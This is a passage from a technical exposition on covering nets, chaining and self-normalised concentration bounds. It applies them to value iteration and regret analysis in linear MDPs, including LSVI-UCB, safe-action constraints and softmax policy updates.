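The bounded-differences inequality gives a high-probability bound on how far ‖Z̄‖ exceeds its mean. If f is a function of n independent inputs, and changing the i-th input alone changes f by at most cᵢ, then f exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)). Replacing one noise vector moves Z̄ by at most 2√d/n, so it changes ‖Z̄‖ by at most 2√d/n. The squares of these n bounds sum to 4d/n, so ‖Z̄‖ exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2d)). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, ‖Z̄‖ exceeds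 its mean by at most √(2d log(1/δ)/n).

The mean itself comes from expanding the square. The expected value of ‖Z̄‖² is 1/n² times the sum of the expected inner products of Zᵢ and Zⱼ over all i and j. When i and j differ, the expectation is zero, because the vectors are independent and have mean zero. The other n terms are at most d each. The mean of ‖Z̄‖² is thus at most d/n, and the mean of ‖Z̄‖ is at most √(d/n). Together,

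‖Z̄‖ ≤ √(d/n) · (1 + √(2 log(1/δ))).

For the numbers in the table this is 0.034, a quarter of the best value that the net gives.

HDS's *Exercise 2.16* (2020), a worked solution to a textbook problem, uses the same approach for sums of bounded random vectors and notes that it could fail because independence alone does not remove the cross terms. If every Zᵢ equals the same fixed vector, the vectors are technically independent, but their average never shrinks. Likewise, averaging a planner's biased estimates does not reduce their bias.

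A sharper inequality needs no separate estimate of the mean. Pinelis (2012), in *Optimum bounds for the distributions of martingales in Banach spaces*, proved exponential bounds for sums of random vectors in a broad class of spaces. In ordinary Euclidean space, one of them gives

Pr( ‖Z̄‖ ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/(2d)).

The right-hand side equals the Hoeffding bound for a single net point. The proof tracks the expected hyperbolic cosine of a multiple of the partial sum's length and shows that adding one more mean-zero vector multiplies it by at most a known factor. The vectors do not have to be independent, as long as each has mean zero given all the earlier ones.

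Solving for t gives √(2d log(2/δ)/n), or 0.027 in the example. The lemma did not need its net, because the net bound is never smaller than Pinelis's, however few points are needed to cover the feature image. The net bound replaces log(2/δ) with log(2N(η)/δ) and adds a remainder. To bring it down to 0.027, a planner would need about 3 million noise vectors instead of 100,000.

This bound can be improved only slightly without further assumptions. If all ten coordinates of Z equal the same random sign, then ‖Z̄‖ is √10 times the absolute value of an average of n signs, and it exceeds 0.0196 with probability about 5%. Any bound that covers this case at δ = 0.05 must therefore be at least about 0.0196.

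### Where the factor √d is lost

The noise in the last example varies as much as possible in one direction. For u = (1, …, 1)/√d, the inner product ⟨u, Z⟩ is √d or −√d, so its variance is d. The bound at a single net point therefore cannot be improved for this u.

But the same noise has no variance in the directions perpendicular to u. In general, the variances of Z along any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to the expected value of ‖Z‖², which is at most d. If d = 10, for example, one direction can have variance 10, or all ten can have variance 1, but they cannot all have variance 10. The union bound ignores this limit on the total and uses the worst-case variance at each of the N(η) points, although most of them cannot have it. Since log N(η) is also of order d, the product under the square root is of order d², while the true quantity is of order d.

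A proof that takes into account what is known about the noise in each direction can use a net without losing the factor √d. In the sampling design described earlier, the planner draws separately from d different pairs, so the coordinates of Z are independent and the variance is at most 1 in every direction. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all nd independent terms uⱼZᵢⱼ, gives the tail bound 2 exp(−nt²/2) at each net point, with no d in the exponent. The union bound then gives √(2 log(2N(η)/δ)/n), which is of order √(d/n) up to a logarithm.

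Regression in linear MDPs relies on a refined version of the direct argument. Hong and Tewari consider noise terms φᵢεᵢ, where φᵢ is the feature vector of the i-th sample and εᵢ is a single random error. They measure the sum of these vectors in a norm weighted by the inverse of Λ = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ, where λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. For errors of constant size, the squared weighted length is at most of order d log n + log(1/δ), and this one inequality controls the error in every feature direction. Because Λ is large in directions that the data cover well, the inequality also gives a smaller error in those directions, which a bound on the plain length ‖Z̄‖ cannot do. Hong and Tewari's proof does use a net, but over value functions rather than feature vectors.

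### Features that are mixing weights

Treating the whole ball as the feature image can be wasteful too. The dial's features are non-negative and sum to 1, like those of any linear MDP whose next state comes from a mixture of d fixed distributions. For such a vector v, the inner product ⟨v, Z̄⟩ is a weighted average of the coordinates of Z̄, so it cannot exceed the largest of them in absolute value. A union bound over the d coordinates is then enough. Each coordinate lies in an interval of width 2, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

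sup |⟨v, Z̄⟩| ≤ √( 2 log(2d/δ) / n ).

For ten features this bound is 0.011, compared with 0.027 for the whole ball. For d = 10,000 and the same n, it is 0.016, while the bound for the ball is 0.86, which is practically useless when V lies between 0 and 1. The argument needs no net, even though the feature vectors may form a continuum, because they all lie in a polytope with d corners and a linear function on a polytope is largest at a corner.

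Such a polytope also has a much smaller covering number than the ball. Vershynin shows that a polytope with N corners inside the unit ball can be covered by at most Nᵏ balls of radius 1/√k, for any whole number k. The proof approximates each point of the polytope by an average of k randomly chosen corners and bounds the error with the same variance calculation used for the mean of ‖Z̄‖. With 10,000 corners and η = 0.1, which gives k = 100, the metric entropy is at most 921, whereas the ball formula gives about 34,000. A union bound over the corners is still simpler and better than any bound from this net.

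### A half-resolution net

In the three-step proof, η has to be small because the remainder is bounded using ‖Z̄‖ ≤ √d, the largest length Z̄ could have. Its typical length is smaller by a factor of √n. An alternative is to leave ‖Z̄‖ in the inequality and solve for it.

Take a net of the unit sphere at resolution 1/2, which needs at most 5ᵈ points. Let v be the unit vector along Z̄, and u a net point within 1/2 of it. Then

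‖Z̄‖ = ⟨v, Z̄⟩ ≤ |⟨u, Z̄⟩| + ½‖Z̄‖,

and moving the last term to the left gives ‖Z̄‖ ≤ 2 max |⟨u, Z̄⟩|, with the maximum over the net. The remainder is gone, and so is log(1/η), because the resolution stays fixed as n grows. In return, the bound at the net points doubles:

‖Z̄‖ ≤ 2 √( 2d (d log 5 + log(2/δ)) / n ).

This bound equals 0.126 in the running example. For a general resolution ε below 1, Vershynin gives the factor 1/(1−ε) in place of 2. A net with ε = 1/4 has up to 9ᵈ points, but its factor is only 4/3, which lowers the bound to 0.096. If the noise coordinates are independent, the same net gives 0.030. If they can depend on each other arbitrarily, the bound from the net with ε = 1/2 is still of order d/√n, because it uses the worst-case variance d at every point.

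Anand and colleagues use a half-resolution net for a different average, that of κ independent random vectors of length at most 1 in p dimensions. Their bound on its distance from the mean is of order √((p + log(1/δ))/κ). The direct argument gives (1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√κ, which does not depend on p. With p = 10, κ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the net bound is 0.40 and the direct bound is 0.11.

The argument works for the sphere because the difference v − u is a multiple of another vector on the sphere, so the quantity being bounded also controls the remainder. A small feature image usually lacks this property. Suppose the only feature vectors are (1, 0) and (cos θ, sin θ), and they are less than 1/2 apart. Then (1, 0) alone is a net of resolution 1/2. If the noise affects only the second coordinate, the error is always zero at (1, 0) but not at the other vector, so doubling the error at (1, 0) does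 not bound the error at the other vector. For a set like this, a proof has to cover the whole sphere or return to a fine net with a remainder.

Nets of resolution 1/2 or 1/4 are most useful for random matrices. The operator norm of an m × k matrix A is the largest value of ⟨Ax, y⟩ over unit vectors x and y. Vershynin covers both unit spheres at resolution 1/4, which loses a factor of 2, and takes a union bound over at most 9ᵐ⁺ᵏ pairs of net points. If the entries are independent random signs, the norm is at most a constant times √m + √k with high probability. The direct argument would treat the matrix as one long vector and bound the norm by that vector's length, which is always √(mk). For a 100 × 100 matrix this bound is 100, while the norm is at least 10 and, with high probability, at most a constant times 20. The net gives a better bound because the pairs (x, y) make up only a small part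 of the unit ball in 10,000 dimensions, and because independence keeps the variance of ⟨Ax, y⟩ small for each pair. Vershynin uses the same method to show that a d × d covariance matrix can be estimated from a number of samples proportional to d, if the distribution has suitably light tails.

### Nets at many scales

A fine net has many points that lie close together and have nearly equal errors, but the union bound adds a separate failure probability for each one. Chaining avoids this by using a sequence of nets, with resolutions 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

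For each feature vector v, let vₖ be its nearest point in the net at resolution 2⁻ᵏ. The proof reaches v through these approximations:

⟨v, Z̄⟩ = ⟨v₀, Z̄⟩ + ⟨v₁ − v₀, Z̄⟩ + ⟨v₂ − v₁, Z̄⟩ + …

Since vₖ and vₖ₋₁ are both close to v, they are at most 3 · 2⁻ᵏ apart, and the noise along their difference is correspondingly small. There are at most N(2⁻ᵏ)² possible differences at level k, so a union bound over them adds a factor of about √(log N(2⁻ᵏ)). For the ball, this factor grows like √(dk), while the bound on the length of the differences halves at each level. The sum of the noise bounds over all levels therefore converges, and δ can be split among the levels.

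Richard Dudley showed in 1967 that the total is at most a constant times the integral of √(log N(ε)) over all resolutions ε. If N(ε) is at most (3/ε)ᵈ, the integral from 0 to 1 is about 1.4√d. A single net gives √(d log(3/η)) instead, which is 2.8√d at η = 0.001, 3.9√d at a millionth, and larger still for finer nets. Chaining removes log(1/η) but does not recover the factor √d on its own. Noise with variance d in some direction still leads to d/√n, and noise with independent coordinates to √(d/n). Dudley's inequality also has an unspecified constant, so a single net may well give a smaller bound at realistic sample sizes.

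*Chaining methods continued* (Nelson, 2016) compares these methods on a set for which the right answer is known. The noise is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the set contains all vectors whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to 1. As with mixing weights, the largest inner product between the noise and a vector in the set equals the largest absolute value among the noise coordinates, which is of order √(log d). A union bound over the infinite set gives no useful bound. The best single net gives a bound of order (d log d)^(1/4), and Dudley's inequality gives one of order (log d)^(3/2), which is much closer for large d but still too big.

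A refinement called generic chaining recovers the correct order. Dudley's argument adds up the worst approximation error at each level, even if the worst case occurs at a different v each time. Generic chaining first adds up the errors along the path to each v, then takes the largest total. For Gaussian noise, Michel Talagrand proved that the best bound of this kind is always correct up to a constant factor. Finding the right sequence of nets can be difficult. When Nelson worked on this example with Eric Price and Mary Wootters, Nelson and Price obtained log d before Wootters found a sequence that gives √(log d), a bound that also follows in one line from a union bound over the corners of the polytope.

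For sets of vectors in a fixed number of dimensions, chaining improves the error bound by at most a logarithmic factor. The improvement is larger for sets of functions. One example is the set of all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant 1, where the error is the largest error of a sample mean of n draws over the set. Vershynin bounds the metric entropy of this set by a constant times 1/ε, where the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any point. A single net at resolution ε gives an error of order √(1/(εn)) + ε. The best choice is ε = n^(−1/3), which gives an error of order n^(−1/3). Chaining gives an error of order n^(−1/2), the same as for one function fixed in advance, because the integral of √(1/ε) from 0 to 1 is finite. With a million samples, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

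Chaining also works when no useful bound on the remainder exists. A single net requires a limit on how fast the error can change between neighbouring points. In the linear case that limit is ‖Z̄‖, but a rough random function may have no finite slope anywhere. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that models unknown dynamics by Gaussian processes, random functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The covariance function determines how much two values typically differ. An earlier theorem for this algorithm required the covariance function to be four times differentiable. Flynn and colleagues require only that it be bounded and change by at most L‖y − z‖^α when one of its arguments moves from y to z, for some α between 0 and 1.

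Under this condition, the mean squared difference between the function's values at x and y is at most 2L‖x − y‖^α. On a bounded region, the metric entropy for this distance grows only like log(1/ε), so Dudley's integral is finite. But the states in the model can take any value because the noise is Gaussian, and no finite net covers an unbounded space. The proof therefore first shows that, with high probability, the states the agent visits stay within a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

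## Handling value functions estimated from the same data

Every bound in the previous section assumes that the function V was chosen before sampling. Value iteration on estimated transitions satisfies this assumption only in its first round. In later rounds, it averages a V that was computed from the same samples. Conditional on such a V, the error vectors Z₁, …, Zₙ no longer have mean zero, so neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the bounds on ‖Z̄‖ apply.

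### How reused samples bias an average

When V depends on the same samples used to estimate its mean, the worst-case error does not shrink as the sample size n grows. If y₁, …, yₙ are drawn from a distribution with a density, and V is 1 at these points and 0 elsewhere, then the sample mean of V is 1 and its true mean is 0 for every n. So no sample size makes sample means simultaneously accurate for all functions with values between 0 and 1. A net over feature vectors does not help, because it bounds how the error varies between state-action pairs, and here the error is already 1 at a single pair.

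Value iteration cannot fit its functions to the data this closely, but taking maxima over noisy estimates still introduces a bias. Suppose a planner has two candidate functions with the same true average, and their sample means have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. The larger sample mean is on average 0.56s too high. With 100 such candidates the largest is about 2.5s too high, and with a million about 4.9s. The bias grows roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it stays moderate even for a very long list, as long as the list is finite.

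### A net over value functions

The value functions that a planner can produce in a linear MDP form an infinite set, but d numbers describe each of them. With a linear reward, the estimate r(x,a) + γ⟨φ(x,a), ŵ⟩ equals ⟨φ(x,a), θ + γŵ⟩, so every round of value iteration produces a function of the form

V_w(x) = max_a ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩.

The set of all such functions with ‖w‖ ≤ R has a log η-covering number of at most d log(1 + 2R/η), where the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any state.

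To prove this, take two weight vectors w and w′ and a state x, and let b be the action that attains the maximum in V_w(x). Then

V_w(x) − V_w′(x) ≤ ⟨φ(x,b), w⟩ − ⟨φ(x,b), w′⟩ ≤ ‖w − w′‖,

because V_w′(x) is at least ⟨φ(x,b), w′⟩ and feature vectors have length at most 1. Exchanging w and w′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two functions differ by at most ‖w − w′‖ at every state. An η-net of the ball of radius R therefore gives an η-net of the functions, and the volume argument limits its size to (1 + 2R/η)ᵈ.

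Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears in this bound. Planners usually clip their value functions to the range from 0 to M, and the bound still holds because clipping never increases the difference between two functions.

The lecture slides *Exploration in Linear MDPs (Part II)* turn such a cover into a uniform guarantee by the same steps as for a net of feature vectors. For sample means at m state-action pairs, with n draws at each, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ every clipped V in the set has an error of at most

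M √( (log(2m/δ) + d log(1 + 2R/η)) / (2n) ) + 2η

at every one of the m pairs. The remainder is 2η because replacing V by its nearest net point changes both the sample mean and the true average by at most η. The planner may now choose V after seeing the data, and may do so in every round, because the inequality already holds for every function it could choose. Linearity carries the bound from the sampled pairs to all others, with a factor that depends on which pairs the planner sampled.

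Suppose the planner samples the dial at u = 0, 1/2 and 1 and gets sample means m₀, m₁ and m₂. The fitted weights are then (m₀, 2m₁ − (m₀+m₂)/2, m₂). If the sample means are between 0 and 10, this vector and θ + 0.9ŵ both have length at most 20, so R = 20 is enough. At η = 0.01, the log covering number is at most 3 log(4001) ≈ 24.9. With δ = 0.01 and a first term of 0.1, the planner needs about 32,000 draws per pair for a function fixed in advance and about 156,000 for the whole set. Reusing the data for any number of rounds therefore takes about five times as many draws and adds an error of 0.02 from the remainder.

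### LSVI-UCB: regression with an exploration bonus

Jin and colleagues use LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds) for an agent that has to explore without a simulator. The agent plays K episodes of H steps, T = KH steps in all, and value functions lie between 0 and H.

Before each episode the algorithm works backwards from the last step to the first. At step h it takes the feature vectors φ_τ of the state-action pairs visited at that step in earlier episodes τ and forms the matrix Λ = λI + Σφ_τφ_τᵀ. It then fits a weight vector w by regularised least squares, where the target for each earlier visit is the observed reward plus V_{h+1}, the current value estimate for the next step, at the state that followed. Finally it sets

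Q_h(x,a) = min{ ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ + β √(φ(x,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x,a)), H }, with V_h(x) = max_a Q_h(x,a).

During the episode, the agent picks the action with the largest Q_h at each step.

The term with the multiplier β is the exploration bonus. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples m in the direction φ, so the bonus is β/√m. In a finite MDP with one coordinate per state-action pair, m is the number of visits plus λ. The bonus raises the estimate most where data are scarce. If β is large enough, Q_h is at least Q⋆_h everywhere with high probability. An action with a high estimate is then either good or poorly explored, and if it is poorly explored, trying it supplies the missing data.

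The regression at step h averages V_{h+1} over states that the agent reached at step h+1 in earlier episodes. V_{h+1} depends on those same states because the regression that produced it used their features.

### Self-normalised concentration

For a fixed V, the relevant tool is the weighted-length bound from the previous section on sums of vectors φ_sε_s, where the agent chooses φ_s before the error ε_s appears and may base its choice on everything seen so far. Suppose that each ε_s has mean zero given the past and tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum over s up to t satisfies

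‖Σφ_sε_s‖²_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ 2σ² ( ½ log(det Λ / det(λI)) + log(1/δ) )

for all t simultaneously. The left-hand side is the squared length weighted by Λ⁻¹, and the logarithm of the determinant ratio is at most d log(1 + t/λ). The bound is called self-normalised because the random matrix Λ, built from the same vectors φ_s, sets the scale. With d = 1 and φ_s = 1, the inequality says that a sum of t errors is at most about √t in size, up to a logarithm.

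The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied in this weighted norm, turns the bound into one on the prediction error. The noise in the estimate at (x,a) is φᵀΛ⁻¹Σφ_sε_s, which is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) times the weighted norm of the sum Σφ_sε_s. The bonus is β times the first factor, so β only has to exceed the second.

Since V_{h+1} is not fixed, Jin and colleagues prove a uniform version. Take any V in a class with covering number N(η), write it as a net point plus a difference of at most η, and use the fact that (a+b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². After k episodes, the squared weighted length is at most

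4H² ( (d/2) log(1 + k/λ) + log(N(η)/δ) ) + 8k²η²/λ

for every V in the class. The remainder contains k² because the inequality concerns a sum of k errors instead of an average. The choice η = dH/k brings it down to 8d²H² when λ = 1.

If the class contained only greedy values of linear Q-functions, log N(η) would be of order d up to a logarithmic factor, as is the term before it. Covering the value functions would then not change the order of the bound.

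### The cost of covering the bonus

The value functions of LSVI-UCB also contain the bonus, which depends on a d × d matrix. To cover them, Jin and colleagues combine β and Λ into A = β²Λ⁻¹, so that the bonus becomes √(φᵀAφ). Because |√s − √t| ≤ √|s − t|, two value functions with parameters (w, A) and (w′, A′) differ by at most

‖w − w′‖ + √‖A − A′‖,

where the length of a matrix is that of the vector of its d² entries. A net for w at resolution η/2 and a net for A at resolution η²/4 are therefore enough. If ‖w‖ ≤ L and β ≤ B, the ball formula in d and d² dimensions gives

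log N(η) ≤ d log(1 + 4L/η) + d² log(1 + 8√d B²/(λη²)).

The matrix A is symmetric, so it has only d(d+1)/2 free entries. Counting only these could roughly halve the second term but would not change its order.

The table below lists the sizes of the parts of the bracket in the uniform bound for d = 10, H = 10, λ = 1, δ = 0.01, k = 10,000 episodes and η = dH/k = 0.01. It uses 1 for the constant in β, which Jin and colleagues leave unspecified.

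| Part of the bound | Size |
|---|---|
| Noise for one fixed function, (d/2) log(1 + k) | 46 |
| Net for the weight vector w | 147 |
| Net for the bonus matrix A | 2,460 |
| Failure probability, log(2/δ) | 5 |

The matrix accounts for more than 90% of the total. The squared weighted length is therefore of order d²H² up to logarithms, so β must be of order dH. The size of the net depends on B, which limits β, but B appears only inside a logarithm. A large enough constant in β therefore satisfies both requirements, despite the apparent circularity.

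The guarantee is loose at practical sample sizes. With these numbers, the bonus multiplier is about 1,070, compared with about 100 for a fixed function. Values never exceed H = 10, so the bonus is uninformative until the agent has more than 11,000 effective samples in a direction, and this example has only 10,000 episodes.

### From the bonus to the regret

Jin and colleagues prove by backward induction that Q_h is at least Q⋆_h. At step h, the regression error is at most the bonus. The rest of the difference between Q_h and Q⋆_h is the average of V_{h+1} − V⋆_{h+1} over the true next-state distribution, which is non-negative by the induction hypothesis.

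According to the lecture slides, this argument differs from the one for finite MDPs. There the proof can average V_{h+1} − V⋆_{h+1} over the estimated distribution, which leaves an estimation error for V⋆ alone, and V⋆ does not depend on the data. Regression estimates don't allow this step. They give the sampled state from episode τ the weight φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_τ, which can be negative, so an average of non-negative numbers with these weights may be negative.

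With optimistic estimates, the agent's shortfall in an episode is at most the estimated value minus the true value of the policy it follows. Expanded step by step, this difference is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, plus mean-zero errors that total only about H√T over all episodes.

The bonuses cannot stay large for long. Each new vector φ raises log det Λ by log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), and with λ = 1 the total rise over K episodes is at most d log(1 + K). The sum of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ at any one step h is therefore at most 2d log(1 + K). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the square roots is at most √(2dK log(1 + K)). Multiplying by H steps and by β of order dH gives, up to logarithms,

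dH · H · √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T).

The regret bound of LSVI-UCB does not depend on the number of states or actions. If the logarithm of the net's size were only d log(1/η), the bonus multiplier would be of order H√d and the regret bound would be smaller by a factor of √d.

### Removing the extra factor

He, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, removed this factor by splitting the estimated value function into two parts:

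V_{h+1} = V⋆_{h+1} + (V_{h+1} − V⋆_{h+1}).

The optimal value function V⋆ is unknown but does not depend on the samples, so the self-normalised inequality applies to it without a cover. The difference between the estimated value function and V⋆ does depend on the samples, so it needs a cover, whose log size scales as d². As the estimates improve, this difference shrinks and so does its noise. Eventually its noise is smaller than the noise from V⋆, even after multiplying by the factor that the cover introduces.

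To exploit this, the algorithm must estimate the variance of each sample, and it weights the sample in the regression by the inverse of that estimate. It also maintains a pessimistic value function alongside the optimistic one, so that the gap between them bounds V_{h+1} − V⋆_{h+1}. The variance weights also save a factor of √H, because LSVI-UCB allows for errors of size H at every step, while the variances of the value functions along an episode add up to only about H².

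Weighting the samples can enlarge the cover. The algorithm fixes a sample's weight when it collects the sample, so the variance estimate has to remain valid in all later episodes. He et al. ensure this by taking the minimum of the new optimistic estimate and all earlier ones, so that the estimate never increases. A minimum of l functions needs a net for each of them, so the log covering number grows in proportion to l. If the algorithm updated the estimate in every episode, l would equal K and the bound would be useless.

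The algorithm recomputes its value functions only when the determinant of the regression matrix at some step has doubled since the last update. This happens at most about dH log₂(1 + K) times, or about 1,330 times for d = H = 10 and K = 10,000 episodes. Between updates the agent uses an outdated bonus, but the doubling rule guarantees that this bonus is at most √2 times the current one. Updating rarely also makes the running time grow in proportion to K instead of K².

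The resulting regret is of order

d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸

up to logarithms. Zhou and others had proved in 2021 that no algorithm can do better than d√(H³K), so later work can improve the first term only by logarithmic factors. The second term doesn't grow with K, but it is enormous. For d = H = 10, it is 10¹⁵, and the first term overtakes it only after about 10²⁵ episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound for LSVI-UCB is the smaller of the two until about 10²³ episodes. The result settles how regret grows in the long run, but it does not give a better guarantee for any realistic experiment.

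Hu et al. (2022) had earlier claimed the same rate. He et al. found an error in the part of the proof that used a separate sequence of over-optimistic value functions, meant to keep the estimates monotone. Hu et al. later repaired the proof by adopting the rare updates.

### Fresh samples and auxiliary MDPs

A planner with a simulator can avoid the covering net by drawing fresh samples in every round. The value function then depends only on earlier batches, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the new batch. However, the planner needs a full batch in each round, and the number of rounds is roughly 1/(1−γ) times a logarithmic factor.

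For the dial, value iteration from zero takes 44 rounds to bring its own error below 0.1. A union bound over 44 rounds and three pairs requires about 51,000 fresh draws per pair in each round, or 2.2 million per pair in total, compared with 156,000 for the net. In this bound, however, the number of draws the net requires grows in proportion to d, while the number of fresh draws per pair hardly changes. If R stayed at 20, fresh sampling would start to require fewer draws than the net at about 70 features.

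The same trade-off appears for agents that explore. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Asad and colleagues, 2026) analyses two versions of one algorithm. The version that collects new trajectories for every policy update needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories, while the version that reuses all past data needs on the order of 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 100 trajectories, before constants. Both rates match the best known for their setting.

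Another approach keeps all the data but changes the MDP in the proof. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) applies it to the empirical MDP of a finite problem. To bound the error at a state s, the proof uses a copy of the empirical MDP in which s is absorbing and gives a reward of (1−γ)u per step, so the value of s is u. The optimal value function of this copy does not depend on the samples drawn at s, so averaging it over those samples gives an unbiased estimate.

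If u equals the value of s in the original empirical MDP, the two MDPs have the same optimal value function. That value depends on the data, so the proof takes a union bound over a grid of possible values of u. Changing u changes the value function by at most the same amount in every state, so Agarwal and colleagues need only about 1/(1−γ)² grid points, or 100 when γ = 0.9. A one-dimensional grid for each state replaces a net over entire value functions. A naive uniform bound over all policies would give a sample size that grows with S². The method gives the optimal sample size for finite MDPs, up to logarithmic factors, and works with any planning algorithm that solves the empirical MDP accurately.

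The argument relies on the samples at s affecting only the estimated transitions at s. In a regression, every sample influences the estimates at all states, so the construction does not carry over directly to linear MDPs with continuous state spaces.

### When the allowed actions depend on the data

The proof that greedy values have a small cover compares two maxima over the same set of actions. If the set depends on the data, the comparison can fail. This happened in a 2021 paper by Amani and others on safe reinforcement learning.

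In linear MDPs with instantaneous safety constraints, each action has an unknown cost that is linear in the features, and the agent must keep the cost below a threshold τ at every step. The agent knows one safe action in each state and estimates from data which others are safe. Its value function is the maximum of Q over the estimated safe set. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found that an earlier proof for this setting used the covering bound from Jin and colleagues, which assumes a fixed set of actions. Here the set depends on the data, and two agents with identical Q-functions but slightly different safe sets can have very different value functions.

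Roknilamouki and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the covering number is at least the number of states. A union bound still works for a finite MDP because it depends only on the logarithm of the covering number. But a continuous variant of their example has no finite net at any resolution below 1/6. Let the state s lie between 1/2 and 1, let the actions be the numbers in [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1], and let Q(s,a) = a. An action is allowed if g·s·a ≤ 1/3, where g is an estimated parameter between 1/2 and 1, so the action 2/3 is allowed exactly when g·s ≤ 1/2. For any two parameters g < g′, consider the state s = 1/(2g). Its value, which is the largest allowed action, is 2/3 under g and 1/3 under g′. Since the two value functions differ by 1/3 at this state, they can't share a net point at a resolution below 1/6, and there are uncountably many such functions.

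The jump occurs because no actions exist between 1/3 and 2/3. Amani and others had assumed that the available feature vectors are star-convex around the known safe action, meaning that every point on the straight line from the safe action's feature vector to any other available one is also available. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the theorem can be repaired with a different proof. They compare two value functions through a third with the objective of one and the safety constraint of the other. If the constraint changes by Δ, the agent can satisfy the new constraint by moving a barely safe action towards the known safe action, keeping a fraction τ/(τ+Δ) of the distance. The value function therefore changes gradually. The net has to be finer when τ is small, which adds a factor of √log(1/τ) to the bonus multiplier. This factor is about 2.1 for τ = 0.01, so the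 original rate was nearly right despite the error in its proof.

Star-convexity often fails in practice. For example, a car merging into traffic can go before an approaching vehicle or wait for it, but speeds in between would cause a collision. For such cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues assume that all feature vectors close to the safe action are available, and they impose a condition near the safety threshold. Their agent spends the first episodes sampling close to the safe action and begins to optimise only once the estimated safe set is stable. In a simulated merging task with 2,000 such episodes, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes and the agent never violated the constraint.

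### Policies that accumulate over time

Softmax policies cause a related difficulty. Many algorithms do not act greedily and instead update a policy gradually, multiplying the probability of each action by exp(αQ_k(x,a)) after episode k, where α is a step size. The policy after k updates is

π(a|x) proportional to exp( α(Q₁(x,a) + … + Q_k(x,a)) ).

A softmax policy's value estimate is the average of the latest Q-function under the policy's action probabilities. With a single Q-function in the exponent, the cover is only slightly larger than for greedy policies, because softmax probabilities change smoothly with Q. With k clipped Q-functions in the exponent, each with its own weight vector and bonus matrix, the same method needs k nets, and the log covering number is of order kd². The bonus multiplier then grows like √k, and the regret bound after K episodes is proportional to K, a rate that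 holds even for an algorithm that never learns.

Sherman et al. (2024) and Cassel and Rosenberg (2024) avoid this by not clipping the estimates. A sum of linear functions is linear, so a single weight vector describes it. If the algorithm also updates the bonus matrix only rarely, the bonuses between two updates have the same shape and add up to a multiple of one bonus. But without clipping, the estimates could grow too large. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses Cassel and Rosenberg's remedy, which multiplies each feature vector by a factor close to 1 where data are plentiful and close to 0 where they are scarce.

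Lin and colleagues keep the clipping but change the policy. After each update, they fit a softmax policy with a fixed number of parameters to the accumulated policy, so the agent no longer has to store all past Q-functions. Their guarantee assumes that the policy features can approximate the estimated Q-functions well, an assumption the 2024 methods do not need.

Yu and colleagues study a harder case, in which the agent must also keep its total cost within a budget. Algorithms for this problem add a weighted penalty for exceeding the budget, and they often mix the policy with a uniformly random one before each update to keep the penalty weight from growing too large. Mixing turns the policy from the exponential of a sum into a weighted sum of several exponentials, with weights that depend on the Q-functions. Yu and colleagues bound the log covering number by order n²d² for n mixing steps.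 Mixing in every episode would make this K²d², so they mix only at regular intervals and add a term to the penalty-weight update that pulls the weight towards zero. Regret and budget violation are then both of order K^(3/4). The bonus multiplier grows in proportion to n, so the bonuses contribute regret of order n√K. Keeping total regret at order K^(3/4) therefore limits n to at most about K^(1/4), or ten mixing steps in 10,000 episodes.

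When losses change arbitrarily between episodes and the agent observes only its own losses, an earlier method reached regret of order √K, but the algorithm itself used a net over policies. It took exponential time because it estimated the expected feature vector of every policy in the net. Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, obtain √K in polynomial time without listing policies. Their algorithm keeps a convex region that contains all achievable expected feature vectors. For each point it proposes in this region, it either finds a mixture of policies whose expected feature vector is approximately that point or shrinks the region to exclude the point. The regret bound is of order d⁵H^(9/2)√K. For d = H = 10, this is smaller than the trivial bound HK only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

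## Choosing where to sample, or judging data already collected

A uniform bound over value functions controls a planner's error at the state-action pairs it sampled. The error can be larger at other pairs, and how much larger depends on which pairs were sampled. If they are well chosen, a few lines of algebra bound the error at every state, without a net over feature vectors.

### Anchor pairs

Yang and Wang's additional condition on the features, mentioned in the background, is the simplest example. Yang and Wang assume that the planner knows d state-action pairs, called anchors, such that every feature vector is a convex combination of the anchors' feature vectors:

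φ(x,a) = λ₁φ(x₁,a₁) + … + λ_dφ(x_d,a_d), with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_d = 1.

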